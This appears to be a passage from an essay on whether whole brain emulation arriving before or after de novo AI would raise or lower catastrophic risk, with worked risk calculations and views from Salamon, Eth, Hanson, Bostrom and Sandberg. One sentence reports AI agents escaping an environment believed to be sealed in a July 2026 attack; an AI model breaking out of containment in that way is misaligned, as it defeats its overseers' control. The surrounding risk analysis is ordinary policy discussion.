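In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon explains why a second transition, to de novo AI, would probably follow emulation. If human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She therefore says that emulation "is not a stable state". A society that starts with de novo AI might go through only one dangerous transition. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*,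 Eth (2017) restates the argument that emulations arriving after de novo AI would add little danger because they would be the weaker party. The design of the human brain limits what an emulation can become, and nothing similar limits de novo AI.

Let a be the chance that the move to emulations ends in catastrophic conflict, and b the chance that the later move to de novo AI does, if society gets that far. The total risk is:

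1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If emulations come first and de novo AI follows, and each step carries a 10 per cent risk, the total risk is 19 per cent. Starting with emulations is safer only if going directly to de novo AI carries a risk of more than 19 per cent.

If emulations did not make the later step safer, b would equal the direct risk, and any risk from emulations would make the longer path riskier. The case for building emulations first therefore depends on how much they lower b. The table uses an assumed direct risk of 20 per cent.

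| Risk of de novo AI once emulations exist | Emulations first is safer if their own risk is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 15.8% |

If the risk from emulations were close to 30 per cent, the upper limit Hanson gave Caplan, starting with them would be the more dangerous option in this example, even if they removed all the later risk.

Hanson's account of gradual change gives one reason to expect a lower b, since engineers would build de novo AI partly from pieces of emulated brains while human institutions were still in place. Bostrom gave other reasons. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and they might therefore find it easier to control.

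Eth argues that emulations would be better than humans at making AI safe. Public debate about whom to upload might favour unusually ethical people, at least at first. The emulations Hanson describes would also be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and perhaps better at preparing for disasters. Fast-thinking emulations could give an AI far more feedback on its behaviour while it was learning human values. But Eth concedes that the world Hanson describes is much more competitive than ours, so firms racing to build de novo AI might treat safeguards as optional.

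Salamon argues that emulating researchers first could give them more time to design safety measures. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before its nearest rival. If the leader in an AI race had the same lead and ran its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years for this work.

They could not use all that time productively. If training an experimental AI took a week, they would wait what felt like 19 years. Salamon sees some advantage in this, because researchers for whom computers seemed slow could keep better track of what their programs were doing. But they would wait just as long to learn whether a safety measure had worked. A rival who stole a copy of the team would also end its lead at once.

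The extra time also adds to the first risk. Four thousand years is 160 generations of 25 years, and at Caplan's 0.5 per cent risk of conflict with humans per generation, the total risk is 55 per cent. This calculation treats generations as independent, which is a weakness. Still, emulations who had worked on AI safety for 4,000 years might build an AI that served them perfectly and had no particular concern for humans, so lowering b for emulations would not necessarily lower it for everyone else.

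### Slow computers, stored scans and theft

The risk from emulations themselves may depend on how fast computers are when emulation arrives. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

Suppose the world can spare enough hardware for 100 emulations when the first one works, and this capacity doubles every two years. The population would take about 20 years to pass 100,000, and legislators could learn from a small population before they had to govern a large one. If the same breakthrough came 20 years later, there could be 100,000 emulations in the first year.

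Hanson had used similar reasoning in 1994 to argue against delaying uploads. He added that a sudden transition could cause military instability, but he saw no other clear military consequences. Soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, yet he regarded this as one more case of labour becoming cheaper, which would not show whether attack had become easier than defence.

Delay would also increase inequality among uploads by making it a greater advantage to be early. Suppose one group of people uploads a calendar year before another. The early group gains one extra year of experience if hardware is so expensive that everyone runs at human speed, but 1,000 years if hardware is cheap enough to run uploads 1,000 times faster.

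Hanson expected delay to make emulations more disruptive. Because a partial emulation is worth so little, computers can become far more powerful than an emulation needs while employers still have no emulations to run on them. But he thought delay would make machines that build objects atom by atom less disruptive, because ordinary manufacturing would improve in the meantime and the new machines would offer less of an advantage over it.

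Cheap hardware could also make the arrival of de novo AI more dangerous, for several reasons that *Superintelligence 27* attributes to Bostrom. Developers with plenty of computing power could succeed by brute force, without understanding what they had built. Small projects that cared less about safety would have a better chance of competing, and the AI could improve faster. *Superintelligence 27* itself questions whether a transition to emulations would be slower, since there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress there. Other things being equal, the hardware argument therefore favours an early arrival for either kind of machine, though that would also leave less time to prepare.

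How suddenly emulations would arrive depends on which necessary technology comes last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios for when computing, scanning and neuroscience would each be good enough. In half of the scenarios that succeeded, emulation arrived before 2064. He also calculated how many emulations a million dollars' worth of computing could run when emulation first arrived.

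If hardware is the last requirement to be met, people will be able to afford at most one human emulation at first, and society will have plenty of warning because researchers can emulate small animals for years beforehand. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough may surprise a society that had stopped paying attention, and computers will already be cheap. Typical outcomes in the model stayed below 1,000 emulations per million dollars, but extreme ones reached billions.

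Hardware came last in 56 per cent of Sandberg's scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When he used different historical data on computing, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent and hardware in 32 per cent. He warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is more useful for identifying what would make the arrival sudden than for estimating how likely a sudden arrival is.

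Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands how they work, because emulations of more people would then exist at the start. If laboratories had stored scans of 500 people when somebody learned to run them, emulations of all 500 could start within months of one another. If the understanding came first, the first person scanned could fill all the available hardware with her copies. Having 500 groups of copies, each from a different person, would probably be safer than having one, because power is harder to seize when many independent parties hold it.

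They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. It is also hard to combine with their advice about slow computers. The most unused hardware may accumulate in the scenario where scans sit in storage until neuroscience catches up. The 500 people would wake up together, but each might be able to make a million copies by the end of the week.

The risk also depends on whether owners can protect their computers. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if property rights in computing power were enforceable, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power were easy to steal. To double in size, a law-abiding clan of 1,000 copies would have to earn or borrow the price of 1,000 more computers, while a clan willing to steal would only have to break into them, and after ten doublings it would have more than a million members. Officials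 could not tax these copies or limit their votes if they did not know the copies existed.

Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on how secure computers are. Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness because there are some arguments that security is achievable.

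The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against that hope, since the agents got out of an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed, though one breach does not prove that insecurity is unavoidable. A thief would also find it hard to hide one of the first emulations, because running it at human speed would mean taking over something like 20,000 advanced chips. Theft would become much more dangerous once a single stolen computer could run an emulation at that speed.

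Hanson expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security, since pirates who stole one copy could torture millions of duplicates into working for them. He thought some emulations might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in. A society that had spent years hunting such pirates would be better prepared for hostile de novo AI.

Emulations would at first cost too much to supervise AI more cheaply than humans can, or to reduce the demand for AI by doing similar work, though supporters of emulation also expect both benefits. At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation that needed 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, while an experienced professional might cost $200. Once emulations became cheap, they would speed up economic growth and increase the demand for computers, which could also bring more money and hardware into AI development.

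Slow, expensive computers make the arrival of emulations safer, but they also prevent emulations from doing much to make de novo AI safe. Society would get both benefits only if emulations came early and computers then improved for decades before de novo AI arrived.

### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Research on emulation might also lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain but does not reproduce any particular person, before it produced an emulation. To copy a whole person, researchers would probably have to learn a good deal about how parts of the brain learn, remember and plan, and AI developers could use those discoveries in their own systems.

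Critics of emulation research conclude that it would do harm until it succeeded completely, because getting some of the brain's abilities into a computer is much easier than getting all of them. They doubt that a secret project could avoid this harm, since the work would take many years and a large staff, and some results would leak.

Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three kinds, and Eth agrees. Its design would be messier than an AI built from scratch, making it harder to align with any chosen values. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation inherits from a person. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve, which falls as machines become more like a brain and then rises steeply as they become nearly exact copies.

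A project that rushed could end up near the bottom of that curve. Suppose a laboratory has scanned Marta but cannot measure how her synapses change over weeks. It could train the missing parts of the model until the model performed well at legal work. The laboratory could easily test whether the model drafts a good contract, but would find it very hard to test whether it learns from a bad year as Marta would. The model might behave like her for half a minute and then slowly become a different person. *Superintelligence 27* notes that preserving human values might require a more accurate copy than making a useful worker does. An employer might therefore stop improving the copy once it could do Marta's job, even if it did not yet have her values.

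A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the direct move to de novo AI carries a 20 per cent risk and neuromorphic AI carries 30 per cent. Suppose also that emulations carry 5 per cent and reduce the later risk from de novo AI to 10 per cent, so that the path through emulations carries 14.5 per cent in total. Let p be the chance that a push for emulation, if it changes what arrives first, leads to emulations and not to neuromorphic AI. The push lowers the overall risk only if:

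14.5p + 30(1 − p) < 20

So p must be above about 65 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that emulation could be the safest path and still be a bad one to start on if researchers were likely to get only part of the way.

Defenders of emulation answer that it may not require much understanding of the brain. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, and Sandberg discussed whether emulation research would speed up AI and concluded that it might not help much. A project could record and reproduce the brain's details without working out the algorithms behind them. 80,000 Hours, however, thinks the data gathered along the way could easily give researchers insights that help them build neuromorphic AI.

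Another reply is that a wiring diagram of a whole brain might reveal more about innate drives than about learning. The cortex seems to learn in a fairly uniform way, and AI developers could gain most from discovering how, but thousands of small studies already examine it, so the diagram might add little. The regions behind innate drives, such as loneliness and perhaps compassion, contain many distinct groups of neurons that researchers now study a few at a time. The diagram could show them which groups to study next, and what they learned might help designers give AI better motives.

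This reply defends brain mapping, and some who make it agree that a project to emulate whole people would probably do harm. Critics are wary even of mapping, because AI researchers have often justified work that made AI more capable by promising it would also make AI safer. How much risk people find acceptable depends partly on whether they mainly hope to delay advanced AI or expect it anyway and want to prepare.

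Eth advises supporting only research that speeds up emulation much more than it speeds up neuromorphic AI. He suggests tiny probes that could record activity inside the synapses of a living brain, which he thinks emulation needs. But he also says such probes would greatly help neuroscience, which neuromorphic AI depends on. Salamon is less sure that anyone can favour one over the other. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three would also speed up brain-like AI.

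De novo AI has advanced quickly with little direct help from brain research. The by-product is probably less dangerous than it seemed in 2014, because developers no longer need to understand the brain to build capable systems. A push for emulation is also less likely to change which technology arrives first.

### Emulations in a society that already has capable AI

De novo AI now looks likely to come first. If emulations arrive in a society that has survived the move to capable AI, they can only add to the total risk. For example, if the risk from AI is 20 per cent, and emulations pose a 5 per cent risk to a society that survives it, the total is 24 per cent.

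That further risk might come mainly from humans who used emulation for their own ends. 80,000 Hours warns that digital people, who would not age or die, could make a totalitarian government permanent. A dictator who staffed his ministries with copies of himself would have fewer disloyal officials, and his death would not end his rule. But obedient de novo AI could do much the same and would have been available earlier, so emulation might add little to that danger.

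If AI comes first, emulations would probably arrive more suddenly. AI could do much of the research that emulations still needed, and the computers built for AI would already exist. This resembles Sandberg's scenario in which neuroscience comes last. The effect on wages might still be small, because AI would already be doing most of the work that emulations could do.

If AI comes first, the upload era that Hanson described may never begin. Employers would have little reason to copy the contract lawyer if an AI drafted contracts as well as she did for a fraction of the cost. The chips that ran one early emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a large language model. Without demand for emulated labour, lenders would not finance copies by the million, and Hanson's argument about subsistence wages would apply to the AI instead. He wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level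 AI was available at competitive hardware costs, and that many of his conclusions might then no longer hold.

His claim about social slots would still hold, but more narrowly. Suppose Marta, dying at 80, chooses to be scanned long after her firm gave its junior work to an AI. Her copy would have no job to return to, so nobody would have to redesign an office for her, but she would still have a daughter, a flat and some shares. She would fit into her family better than any de novo AI could, and might take back her place on the board of a charity. A few people might still prefer her as a judge or mediator. Her family would have to settle who owned the flat.

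If de novo AI arrives first, how well an emulated person fits in depends on what the AI has left in place. She will recognise the society if machines that learned from human writing have kept human language, property and courts. But if they have reorganised it around modular software, she will be as lost as any human, and being human-like will no longer help her.

Caplan's warning about human-like minds would also apply somewhat less. People would make emulations to continue particular lives, so there would be fewer of them. If emulations ran at five times human speed, they would go through only five generations in 25 calendar years. If the risk of conflict with humans were 0.5 per cent per generation, the total risk over that period would be about 2.5 per cent, compared with near certainty at 1,000 times human speed. Faster computers could raise the risk again, but emulations would no longer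 be the strongest party in society. Like humans, they would have little to sell and would depend on the AI to respect their property, so emulations and humans might well become allies.

His other claim, that robot-like machines would leave humans in charge, would matter much more. If de novo AI stayed obedient, humans could use it to keep emulations from rebelling, but also to enslave them, which would then be the most likely conflict between humans and emulations. If the AI did not stay obedient, emulations would arrive too late to help.

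Salamon mentions that developers could use a limited, partly controlled AI to create emulations in time for them to help design more powerful AI. This would restore some of the advantages of having emulations first, but only if everyone stopped improving AI for the year or more it would take to scan and test a human brain. Each developer would be tempted to continue while the others waited. If the pause had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a full year.
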